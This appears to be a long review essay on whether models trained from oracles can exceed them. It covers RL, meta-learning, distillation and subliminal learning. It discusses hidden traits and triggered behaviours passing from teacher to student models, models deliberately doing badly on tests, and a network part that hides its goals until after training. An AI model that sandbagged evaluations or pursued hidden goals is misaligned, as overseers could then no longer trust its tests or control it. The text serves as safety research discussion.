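RL doesn't always produce this result. In *Select and Improve* (2026), RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five algebra problems only if its earlier training included some chains of two. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could do each step. *OMEGA* (2025) found that RL made models good at separate mathematical skills, but they usually failed to combine them, and their scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. According to *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), a model can fail to learn from a problem even after it has found correct answers and been rewarded for them.

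These studies suggest that RL can extend a model's capabilities, but usually not by much. It extends them most when the model can already do the parts of a solution and has had some training in combining them. The studies mostly used small models and short training runs, so they are weak evidence about what the largest developers can achieve.

Even if RL only improved reliability, it could still make a model much more capable at long tasks, just as removing an expert's random errors can. If a model's accuracy on each of 20 steps rises from 50% to 99%, its chance of completing the task rises from about one in a million to 82%.

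The comparison with the base model also doesn't account for what the developers knew. If a base model can do something dangerous once in 1,000 attempts, the developers may never have seen it. RL could then make this rare ability reliable, and it would look like a new capability to them.

### Rewards for chess moves

Chess offers a closer comparison with the ChessBench students. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used RL to train three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on about 19,000 puzzle positions. Each model wrote out its reasoning and chose a move, and the reward was the largest ChessBench student's estimate of the chance of winning after that move.

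This kind of RL limits how well a model can learn to play. The highest reward goes to the move the ChessBench student would have chosen, so a model that learned perfectly would play exactly as the student does. Hwang and colleagues describe the method as a form of distillation.

All of their models levelled off at 25% to 30% of puzzles, far below that ceiling. Human experts solve 60% to 80%, and the ChessBench student solves 95.4%. The graded reward still worked better than a reward given only for the best move, from which two of the three models learned nothing. Training first on 1,000 examples of reasoning by o3, a stronger OpenAI model, did not raise the plateau.

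The group thinks the models didn't know enough about chess. When asked for the position after a few given moves, the models never answered correctly. Two later studies support this explanation. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) first trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to predict the best move, after which RL was effective. The resulting model played better than the leading open reasoning models, but its written reasoning often didn't match the move it chose. A developer who relied on that reasoning to learn what the model could do might be misled.

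In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) controlled every stage of training. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally with RL on puzzles. Models that were better at predicting human moves before RL also performed better after it.

They also measured how RL changed the probability of each move. On easy puzzles, it mostly made correct moves that the model already favoured more likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Each side in the dispute therefore describes part of what RL did. For all but the smallest models, the share of puzzles solved within 16 attempts barely changed.

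A language model trained by RL can thus be much weaker at chess than one trained on Stockfish's outputs. Where a strong oracle already exists, supervised training may be both safer and more effective.

### Proofs that no oracle had

Mathematics is different because a checker can exist long before anyone has the answer. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson discusses them in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a square grid of numbers, whose formulas differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant can be calculated quickly. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

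A day later, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about the shortest paths between the corners of many-sided shapes. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls the conjecture one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The disproof passed the proof checker Lean, and the VP ≠ VNP proofs also have Lean versions.

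Nobody could have supplied these proofs as labels, because nobody had them. They are clear examples of a surprise in height, but they don't show that RL was the cause. Models that learn from many sources can sometimes combine knowledge from those sources, and these models' training data included decades of published partial results in mathematics.

Next-word training was also improving quickly at the time. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (OpenAI, 2026) tracks how well OpenAI's models predict unseen code before any RL. From these figures, the evaluation organisation METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. If the chess results of Shen and colleagues apply here, better prediction would also have made any later RL more effective, so it would be hard to separate the contributions of next-word training and RL.

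A checker can also help after training. If a model has a one in 10,000 chance of writing a valid proof, a developer who runs it 30,000 times and keeps any proof that passes the checker has a 95% chance of getting one. This would work even if RL had never extended the model's range. A safety argument that considers only the training method would leave out this use of the checker, just as it would leave out a search program added to a chess network.

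### Is reinforcement learning necessary?

David Silver and Richard Sutton make the broadest case for RL in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that AI systems will soon learn mostly from their own interactions with the world, because human data cannot contain discoveries that people have yet to make. They accept that this brings risks, including fewer opportunities for people to step in, but point out that experiments in the physical world take time, which could slow improvement. If so, new capabilities would appear more slowly in a field like medicine than in a board game that a computer can play millions of times a day.

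The strongest reply is that experience alone isn't yet a practical way to train a language model. Shen and colleagues note that a language model has so many possible outputs that one starting from random weights would almost never earn a reward. In practice, RL begins with a model that has already learned from human text, and the results depend heavily on that starting point. This doesn't rule out that experience could eventually take a model beyond human knowledge.

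Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, thinks RL is necessary for powerful capabilities. In his view, working out something new requires many decisions about what to think about next, and a system gets good at these decisions by learning which lines of thought lead to progress. Imitation can copy the results of other people's thinking, but it doesn't give the system this feedback on problems that nobody has solved.

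However, language models learned to translate and write programs from next-word training, with little or no RL. Distillation can also give a student model abilities that its teacher gained through RL, as it did in the experiments of Yue and colleagues, without the student going through RL itself. Byrnes could answer that the trial and error still had to happen somewhere, either in the teacher or in the people who wrote the text.

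Avoiding RL protects against unknown capabilities if Byrnes is right, but the developer must then give up the most powerful systems or wait for someone else to build the oracle. If he is wrong and supervised training can also produce powerful capabilities, avoiding RL offers less protection than the impact statement implies.

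## Meta-learning

Meta-learning can be fully supervised, with an oracle for every training task. Ruoss and colleagues still group it with self-play and RL, and don't explain why. But they knew the method well, since seven of the ten also worked on *Learning Universal Predictors*, a paper from the same year that tries to take meta-learning as far as it can go.

### Two loops

*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) describes meta-learning as two loops. The inner loop learns one task from its data, and the outer loop changes the learner so that it needs less data or compute for the next task. In the version most relevant here, the outer loop is ordinary training of the weights, and the inner loop is in-context learning, which happens in the network's activations as it reads examples.

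*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019) describes how the two loops fit together. The network starts each task with its memory cleared, receives the data one item at a time, and predicts each item before it appears. Nothing in the data explicitly identifies the task, so to predict later items well, the network has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of task it is.

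The simplest example is a coin of unknown bias. Each task is a new coin whose chance of landing heads, θ, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the first four tosses are heads, heads, heads, tails, the best prediction for the next toss is a 4/6 chance of heads, rather than the more obvious 3/4.

To see why, average over all the coins the network might have received. The chance that a random coin produces those four tosses in that order is

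∫ θ³(1 − θ) dθ = 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20

and the chance that it produces them and then another head is

∫ θ⁴(1 − θ) dθ = 1/5 − 1/6 = 1/30

Out of every 60 coins, about three start this way, and two of those three land heads next. A student with the lowest possible log-loss reproduces the label frequencies for each input, so it should assign heads a probability of 2/3, or 4/6. In general, after h heads in n tosses, this probability should be (h + 1)/(n + 2).

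Statisticians get the same formula from Bayes' rule, by starting with a uniform prior (every bias equally likely) and updating it after each toss. But the network is never given the rule, the prior or the bias of any coin. Its labels are only the results of tosses, never probabilities such as 4/6. It still learns to make inferences, an ability that the coins producing its labels don't have.

Ortega and colleagues trained a very small network on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses. When they plotted the states of its internal memory, these formed a grid much like the one theory predicts, where each point represents a number of heads and a number of tails. The network had in effect learned to count both and ignore their order. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of match in a range of prediction and gambling tasks.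 The trained networks behaved like the ideal Bayesian learner, and the two computations were similar enough that one could approximately simulate the other.

For any collection of tasks τ, the prediction with the lowest average log-loss is

P(next | data) = Σ_τ P(τ | data) × P(next | data, τ)

In meta-learning, the ideal predictor averages what each task would predict, weighting each task by its probability given the data so far. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a network learns this predictor if it can represent it and its training fully converges.

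### How many tasks it takes

The coin network was trained on an endless supply of different coins. Suppose instead that every training coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time. After three heads and a tail, the first type is 16 times as likely as the second, so the ideal network gives heads a probability of about 76%. This network is perfect for its two training tasks, but it can't learn a third. If it is tested on a fair coin, it will still give heads a probability of 76% whenever heads are two ahead, even after 1,000 tosses.

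Real training sets always contain a limited number of tasks, so this analysis seems to offer some reassurance about the breadth of a model's capabilities. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested whether transformers stay within their training tasks.

Each task was a hidden list of eight weights. The network received up to 16 examples. Each example had eight random numbers and a target, their weighted sum plus noise. The network had to predict each target from that example's numbers and the earlier examples. The group varied the number of different weight lists in the training data from a handful to about a million, and tested the networks on new lists.

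They compared each network with two ideal predictors. One, which we call the memoriser, assumes that the hidden weights must be one of the lists in the training data, and has the lowest possible training loss. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that allows for any weights and is the best possible predictor for new tasks.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memoriser and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, training on more examples of the same tasks made the transformer more like the memoriser, while above it, more examples made it more like ridge regression, and it solved new tasks about as well as possible.

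At the upper end of that range, a standard training run contained about 3,900 sequences for each task, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn the individual tasks. Memorising them would have lowered its training loss, but it learned a general method instead, and its loss stayed higher than the memoriser's. Its advantage came from this imperfect fit, as it did for some of the students that beat their oracles.

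The threshold was surprisingly low. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with that number. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Weight decay, which keeps a network's weights small, also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) later found the shift from memorising to generalising consistently across several kinds of task and many experimental conditions. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) distinguishes two thresholds in the number of tasks. The lower one depends on timing, because adding tasks slows memorisation but hardly affects how long the general method takes to form. With enough tasks, the general method forms first. The higher one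 probably depends on capacity, because a network can store and retrieve only so many separate tasks.

Training on a wider variety of tasks may reduce accuracy on those tasks more for some types of learner than for others. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) compared two mathematical models of in-context learning. In both, more variety narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and new tasks. One model became less accurate on the training tasks as a result, while the other mostly just improved on new ones.

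Training on many tasks isn't enough for a network to generalise beyond the range of those tasks. The tasks also need to be varied. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the new tasks came from the same broad distribution as the training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) also varied how widely the training tasks were spread, measured as an angle. With few tasks, the networks generalised poorly. With many tasks from a narrow range, they could solve new tasks within that range but not outside it. They solved tasks from outside the range only when the angle passed about 120°. Using a deeper network or changing the number of dimensions had little effect on that threshold.

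These are all small artificial problems. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide language models' training text into tasks, or how to measure its diversity. But the results show that a developer could make a narrow student more general just by adding tasks, without changing the loss or improving the oracles.

### Exploration without examples of it

Meta-learning can produce students that act and learn from the results, as well as students that only predict, such as a coin network. In *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer using supervised learning and an oracle that always knew the best action.

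Their simplest task resembles a row of five slot machines with different average payouts. Each training example contained a record of some earlier plays on one row. The label was the machine with the highest average payout, which the group could look up because they had created the machines. The oracle therefore had no need to explore, and no label was chosen to gain information about a machine.

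After training, the group gave the transformer new rows of machines and an empty record. It chose each machine with the probability its prediction gave that machine, and the result of each play was added to its input. Over 500 plays, it lost about as little to bad choices as two of the best hand-designed methods for this problem.

The exploration comes from uncertainty about the label. When the record is empty, any of the five machines could be the best, so the student with the lowest loss gives each a probability of 20%. Suppose that after a few plays, machine A has a 70% chance of being the best and machine B a 20% chance. The student then plays B one time in five and learns more about it. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on one machine and the student explores less. This strategy is called Thompson sampling and dates from 1933. Lee and colleagues proved that a student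 that perfectly fits its training data follows this strategy exactly, although for tasks with several steps the proof requires a slightly different form of training.

The same kind of uncertainty harmed the robot that copied a better-informed teacher, because the teacher never showed it how to stop and look. With the slot machines, every play provides information, whatever the reason for playing.

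The student can also learn structure that all its tasks share. In another experiment, the machines' payouts depended on a few hidden features, so playing one machine gave information about similar ones. The training records came from Thompson sampling, which ignored this structure. The transformer learned it, did much better than Thompson sampling, and nearly matched an algorithm that was given the features in advance.

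The student surpassed the source of the records in its input, but not its oracle. The oracle that supplied the labels knew the best machine, so the student could at most match it. Premise 2 therefore holds for choosing the best machine, but it doesn't cover the skill the student gained, which is finding the best machine without knowing it beforehand.

Lee and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated dark room, a 10 × 10 grid with an invisible goal. On 20 goals that were not in its training data, the student earned 61.5 after receiving a record of random wandering that had earned an average reward of 1.1. When the group replaced the perfect labels with actions from agents trained by RL, the results were only slightly worse, so the method doesn't need an all-knowing oracle.

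### Copying a learning process

For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) used a different oracle, an RL algorithm that was still learning. They ran the algorithm separately on many tasks and saved its whole history on each, from its first clumsy attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict the next action from a long stretch of the preceding history. Because the algorithm kept improving, the next action tended to be a little better than the ones before it. The transformer therefore had to learn how attempts and rewards lead to improvement.

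On a new task, the student improves by reading a record of its own attempts, with no change to its weights. In one test, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door on a 9 × 9 grid. Fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 combinations of key and door locations appeared in training, but the student learned to play nearly perfectly on combinations that were mostly new to it.

The student also needed far fewer attempts than the algorithm it had copied. Much of this gain came from how the group recorded the data, so it is weaker evidence against the ceiling than it first appears. The original algorithm ran many copies of itself in parallel and pooled what they learned, while each saved history followed only one copy. That copy seemed to improve faster than its own experience could explain, and the student learned to improve at that pace. The group got a similar effect from an algorithm with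 a single copy by keeping only every tenth episode of its history, so progress that had taken ten episodes appeared to take one.

The student was still slightly worse than the original algorithm at reaching hidden goals, as Premise 2 would predict, but it was much faster at learning where they were. Whether it outperformed its oracle depends on which of these we count as the task. A developer who compared only the final scores would have missed the difference in learning speed, which is more important.

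### Does the oracle matter?

Both groups compared their students with RL², a method in which a network learns to learn by trial and error, for reward. If the oracle limited new capabilities, we would expect RL² to acquire a skill the supervised students lacked. Laskin and colleagues also tested expert distillation, which is their own method with histories that show only an expert who has finished learning.

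| Method | Training signal | Learns new tasks from its own attempts? |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | Reward | Yes |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | The best action | Yes |
| Algorithm distillation | The actions of an algorithm that is still learning | Yes |
| Expert distillation | The actions of an expert | Mostly not |

The reward-trained network and two of the three supervised students acquired the same general ability. Laskin and colleagues' student eventually matched RL² in the dark rooms and came within 13% of it in a more complex three-dimensional maze. Lee and colleagues' supervised student ended up outperforming RL².

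Expert distillation shows that training on many tasks isn't sufficient either. The student trained on the same range of tasks as its more successful counterpart and could continue an expert's play, but its inputs contained no examples of someone making a mistake and then improving. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer also learned from an expert's choices, but its inputs included good and bad plays along with their results. In these comparisons, the content of the inputs mattered more than whether training used labels or rewards.

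### The best possible learner

A student still can't do better on average than the best possible learner for the distribution its tasks come from. If the coins are equally likely to have any bias, for example, no predictor can have a lower average loss than one that gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) after h heads in n flips. For the coins, this ceiling is as reassuring as the one in chess, because we can write down the best learner and see that all it does is count.

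We learn less from the ceiling when the distribution of tasks is broader. *Learning Universal Predictors* considers the extreme case, in which the tasks are all the patterns that a computer program could generate. The best learner for these is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s. It starts with every possible program and gives each a weight of 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the program's length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more. It then discards the programs that contradict the data and predicts the outcome with the most total weight among the rest.

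Suppose the data come from a program 1,000 bits long. Whenever the predictor guesses wrong, it discards the programs that favoured that guess, which held at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, so after m mistakes it is at most 2^(−m). The predictor never discards the true program, which has a weight of 2^(−1000), so it can make at most 1,000 mistakes, however long the data continue.

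A program can in principle produce the games of a chess engine or the works of Shakespeare, and the best learner for this distribution could learn to predict either. Knowing that a student is no better than this learner therefore tells us almost nothing about what the student can do. The student would also have an oracle for every example, since running the program supplies the correct next symbol. Premises 1 and 2 would both be true, but they would not rule out any capability that people are worried about.

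Actual student networks perform far below this ceiling. In one study, researchers generated random programs in a tiny programming language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained networks to predict the output. Larger networks predicted better. On 15 other kinds of problem, such as arithmetic and reversing a string, the transformers were somewhat more accurate than guessing, a gain the researchers describe as small. The transformers also did poorly on sequences of 1,024 symbols after training on sequences of 256.

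There are also reasons to doubt that more computing would close the gap. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, because that would require running every program, including those that never finish. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an argument by Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can keep any of the properties that make the method optimal. *Learning Universal Predictors* suggests that the in-context learning of language models might roughly approximate Solomonoff induction. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) objects that a low prediction loss is weak evidence for this, since a model can achieve it by learning statistical regularities, without weighing up programs.

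Li and Teng worked out what happens when a student is close to the ideal but doesn't reach it. Let η be the student's average excess loss in bits, and let w be the share of the training distribution that belongs to one particular task. They measure error by adding up the squared differences between the student's probabilities and the true ones over a whole sequence. For that task, the student's total error is at most

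1.1 × [log₂(1/w) + η/w]

On a task that makes up one millionth of the distribution, the ideal learner's total error is at most about 14, but the bound for a student with an average excess loss of only 0.01 bits is about 11,000. Li and Teng prove that students can be almost this bad on infinitely many tasks. Averaged over all tasks, however, the student's error exceeds the ideal learner's by at most 0.007.

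The result is partly reassuring, because a student with excellent average scores may be very bad at most unusual tasks. But a developer can't tell from those scores which unusual tasks the student has mastered. The developer can also easily fix the weakness for any chosen kind of task. If the developer devotes 1% of the training to one family of tasks and the student reaches the same accuracy on the new mixture, its average error on that family is at most about 9 above that of the best learner for the family. In this analysis, the mixture of tasks largely determines what the student is good at.

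*Compression via Pre-Trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that shares three authors with the chess paper, found a similar dependence on the training mixture. Small models trained to predict raw data did well on the types of data they had trained on, even when there were several, but transferred poorly to other types. Training on varied data therefore doesn't automatically give a student abilities far outside what it has seen.

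### Hundreds of chess variants

The developer in our earlier example labels positions from hundreds of chess variants, using a strong engine for each variant as the oracle. The student will probably play each of those variants no better than its engine. But if training has produced a general method for learning variants, the student may be able to read a few games of a newly invented one and play it well, even though nobody has built an engine for it yet.

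All the oracles met the argument's requirements, and people may have understood each one perfectly, but none of them could learn a new game. Premise 2 doesn't apply to the new variant, because there is no oracle to compare the student with, and Premise 3 never applied, because the training covered many tasks. The new ability might also appear only when a user supplies the games, after the developer has finished testing. By comparison, the ordinary chess student, which had trained on only one game, made mostly legal moves in Horde but played it badly.

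This is probably the best explanation for why the impact statement classifies meta-learning as risky. If so, the argument depends more on training on a single task than on the oracle, because the number and variety of tasks determine whether the student also learns how to learn others. The oracle limits how well the student performs the tasks it labels.

But the number of tasks depends on how we count them. Predicting the tosses of coins with unknown biases could be one task or infinitely many. A more useful test is whether something important varies between training examples, and whether the input contains clues about it. In ChessBench, the rules and the oracle are always the same, and the input is a single position with at most one move, so the student has nothing to learn from its input except the state of the board. By contrast, for a student that predicts moves in human games, each player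 is a small task of its own, even if the student only ever sees chess.

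## From limited performance to limited risk

Ruoss and colleagues specify in parentheses that their safety argument concerns unknown capabilities "with wide societal impacts". If a student does stay at or below its oracle's level, that limits how well it does its task. Whether it also limits the student's impact depends on how well people understand the oracle, and on what changes when the student is faster, cheaper or easier to get than the oracle.

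### Traits nobody labelled

Premise 4, that people already know what the oracle can do, is weakest when the oracle is a language model, as it usually is when developers train other language models. A student can learn more from such an oracle's answers than they seem to contain.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

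1. Researchers instruct a language model, the teacher, to love cats, and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names cats. In one version with a million lists, it did so in 57% to 80% of its answers (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026).

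Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely required the teacher and student to share a base model, the model they both were before fine-tuning. A simplified calculation suggests why. Let d be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let J record how much each output responds to each weight. The change alters the teacher's output by about Jd. If the student starts from the same base and trains to reduce its squared difference from the teacher's output, its first step changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η is the step size. The overlap between this step and d is

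d · (ηJᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖²

which is never negative. Matching the teacher on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that made the teacher love cats. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so this guarantee disappears.

Without a shared base, the effect is usually weak or absent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many small students and counted how often a student favoured the teacher's animal more than every control student did. This happened in 97% of runs when teacher and student shared a base, with a typical increase of 35 percentage points. It happened in 19% of runs when they differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, with a typical increase of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no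 transfer in either direction between models from two different families.

Even with a shared base, the effect can be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on known as LoRA, although Tang and colleagues got it with full training in a small model. The effect also depended on context. One student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same standard instruction as its training data, but in only 13% without it. Before training, the student mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers.

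In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a new capability, rather than a preference such as a fondness for cats, could pass to a student in the same way. They created a small neural network with random weights that turned four numbers into four others, and fine-tuned a teacher on 50,000 examples until its predictions explained 92% of the variation in the network's outputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. The group removed every digit and every task-related word from its responses, and trained a student with the same base model on the remaining text.

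The student explained 38% of the variation, compared with 27% for a simple linear formula fitted directly to the examples. Before training, the student could hardly produce an answer in the right format. The result required training on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. When trained only on the text, the student learned only the format. But text alone did improve an existing skill. After training on a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions, a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher.

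These students all performed worse than their teachers, as expected from the ceiling, yet they gained abilities that their training examples didn't appear to teach. The developers knew to look for these abilities because they had put them in the teachers. If a teacher had an ability that nobody had noticed, part of it might pass to the student in the same way.

Unwanted traits can also spread through ordinary training data. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of a 32-billion-parameter language model. One tended to accept a risk of harming people to reach a business goal, and the other tended to avoid that risk. Both answered ordinary science and reasoning questions. The researchers kept only the correct answers and used them to train three smaller models, none of which shared a base model with the original two.

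The students became better at answering the questions, and their attitudes to risk moved towards their teachers'. In scenarios that set a business goal against human safety, one student avoided the harmful option 59% of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31% after learning from the other teacher. The effect was weaker with teachers from a second model family. Much of the effect came from the about 2% of tokens where the two teachers would have continued the text differently. Leaving these tokens out of training reduced the first student's gap from 28 points to 20, and another student's from 23 to under 10. Later safety training made the students more cautious but did not remove the difference.

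As with emergent misalignment, the main change was in the students' tendencies. But here the oracle's answers were all correct, so a developer who checked only their accuracy would have found nothing wrong. More data may make the problem harder to avoid, since *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that a hidden trait showed more strongly in students as the training set grew from 10,000 to 60,000 examples.

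None of this applies to the ChessBench students, because they share no base model with Stockfish and cannot express an attitude to human safety. But when one language model learns from another, Premise 4 has to cover the oracle's tendencies and hidden skills as well as its performance on the task.

### What a cheaper copy changes

A student can have important effects even if its oracle is perfectly understood. The largest ChessBench student was about 27 times as fast as its oracle. This had little effect on the world because strong chess engines were already free, but the same speedup could have a large effect where an ability is scarce or expensive.

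Suppose an AI system finds a usable flaw in a piece of software on 2% of its attempts, at a cost of $1,000 each. A student trained on its outputs succeeds only 1% of the time but costs $1 per attempt. With $1,000 to spend, someone using the oracle has a 2% chance of success. Someone using the student can make 1,000 attempts, and if these are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. The student is half as reliable as its oracle on each attempt, so Premise 2 holds comfortably. (The user must also be able to recognise a success, which is often easy with software.)

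Developers already make cheaper copies of this kind. Tang and Yen call it common practice to train small models on larger models' answers. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 along with several smaller models trained on R1's answers, all free to download. Some models trained this way have slightly outperformed the models that produced their training data, but they can spread an ability without doing so.

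Tim Genewein, who co-wrote the chess paper, later led a study of how AI might develop beyond human level. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold each year, as hardware improves by a factor of about 1.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. At a fourfold rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would need about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Prices for reaching a given benchmark score have fallen even faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 10 a year in one study the paper cites and 13 in another.

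These figures combine every source of savings, so they don't show how much distillation contributes. The trend could also slow, or people could use the extra computing for larger models. But the estimate assumes no new abilities. Genewein and colleagues imagine that almost anyone could pay a few dollars for the kind of AI run that recently found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. Defenders would have the same tools, but not everyone installs patches promptly.

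Similarly, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) write in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that automating what people can already do, and running it at much greater scale and speed, could produce results "qualitatively beyond what humans accomplish".

A cheap copy of a known ability is not an unknown capability as defined here, so the conclusion of Ruoss and colleagues could be true even if the copy had wide societal impacts. Premise 4 also has a problem, because people know what an oracle can do at its current price and with its current users, but they may know much less about what would happen if a million people could run it all day. The oracle's existence gives people time to get used to the ability, but the price may fall suddenly when someone releases a small student model.

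### Why testing cannot fill the gap

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests can show that a model has an ability but cannot show the limit of what it can do. If so, a developer who is unsure about the oracle could not rule out unknown capabilities by testing the student before release. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, exploited 5% of software flaws of a certain type. Another team then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% with several attempts. The first result was accurate only for the way the first team had used the model.

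Running more tests helps less than we might expect. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its success rate is below 1%, because a model that succeeded 1% of the time would have a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. But this limit applies only to the same prompts, tools and amount of fine-tuning. And if someone can run many copies of the model, a success rate well below 1% may be enough for one of them to succeed.

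Some behaviour also appears only under conditions that a tester might not try. Dubiński and colleagues trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Student models trained only on numbers from these teachers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with such names, and never on the other prompts. A test without women's names would have missed this behaviour.

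Barnett and Thiergart accept that testing could in principle rule out misuse by people, provided that the evaluators are better than any attacker at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model and the developer stops attackers from stealing the weights. Shah and colleagues take roughly this approach at Google DeepMind. If a model fails tests for a dangerous ability, they would argue that it is safe because it lacks that ability, and they give their testers extra advantages to make up for attackers who try harder. This works less well if the concern is the model itself, which might deliberately do badly on a test or use an ability that no evaluator had brought out.

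An argument from the training method can cover abilities that nobody has thought of testing. We don't need to test whether a ChessBench student can write a computer virus, because its only outputs are 128 ranges of winning chances. This makes the argument valuable where it holds, even if that includes few of the systems people worry about. But Premise 4 can bring back the problem of untested abilities, because if people know an oracle's abilities only from tests, the ceiling limits the student to a level that nobody has been able to measure.

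### Training AI only to imitate people

One proposal for much more general systems is similar to the chess argument, but uses people as the oracle. An AI trained only to imitate people should stay near human level and behave much as people do.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) gives a mathematical version for a learner that acts in the world and can ask a human demonstrator for help. The learner deliberately underestimates the probability of every action and uses the leftover probability to ask. For example, if it estimates that the person would choose action A with 60% to 70% probability and action B with 30% to 40%, it could take A 60% of the time, take B 30% of the time, and ask the person the remaining 10%. As it learns, the ranges narrow and it asks less often. The aim is for events to unfold much as they would have if the person had been acting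 all along. A guarantee of this kind is more reassuring than a limit on test scores, because it concerns what happens in the world.

Language models are a looser version of the same idea, since they first learn to predict mostly human text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers it fairly safe to imitate text written only by people, but warns that a growing share of training text comes from AI systems. An exceptionally strong chess game was almost certainly played by exceptional humans in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022, so a model trained on today's records should predict a computer's moves when continuing such a game. Similarly, a future model asked for an unusually good scientific paper might imitate an AI author whose abilities and intentions people might not understand.

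In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) object that imitation would not keep AI at human level even if people had written all the training text. A model trained on the writing of almost everyone can plan with a breadth of knowledge that no individual has. It can use software tools, including search programs far faster than human thought. It can also run as many copies, which can exchange information much faster than people can by talking or writing. If 1,000 copies each worked ten times as fast as a person, they could do about 27 years of one person's work in a day, provided the work could be divided among them.

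They also doubt that imitation would make a model well behaved. People lie, seek power and try to protect themselves, and a model that has learned to imitate all kinds of people may imitate the wrong kind in a situation its developers did not foresee.

*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) gives the best reply. (Michael Cohen is an author of both papers.) No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let humanity die out if they did. An AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a terrible imitation of any person, and training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from people. Reinforcement learning doesn't, because it rewards competence whether or not the behaviour looks human.

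Most of the opposing arguments that Cohen and Hutter discuss involve a part of the network that develops its own goals and takes over. In one version, this part lets the network imitate people accurately during training, so that training doesn't change it, and acts on its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training it would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and "A rock could do that", so training should gradually replace it with something simpler or more useful. They admit that this argument is not conclusive, since it depends partly on the network's design.

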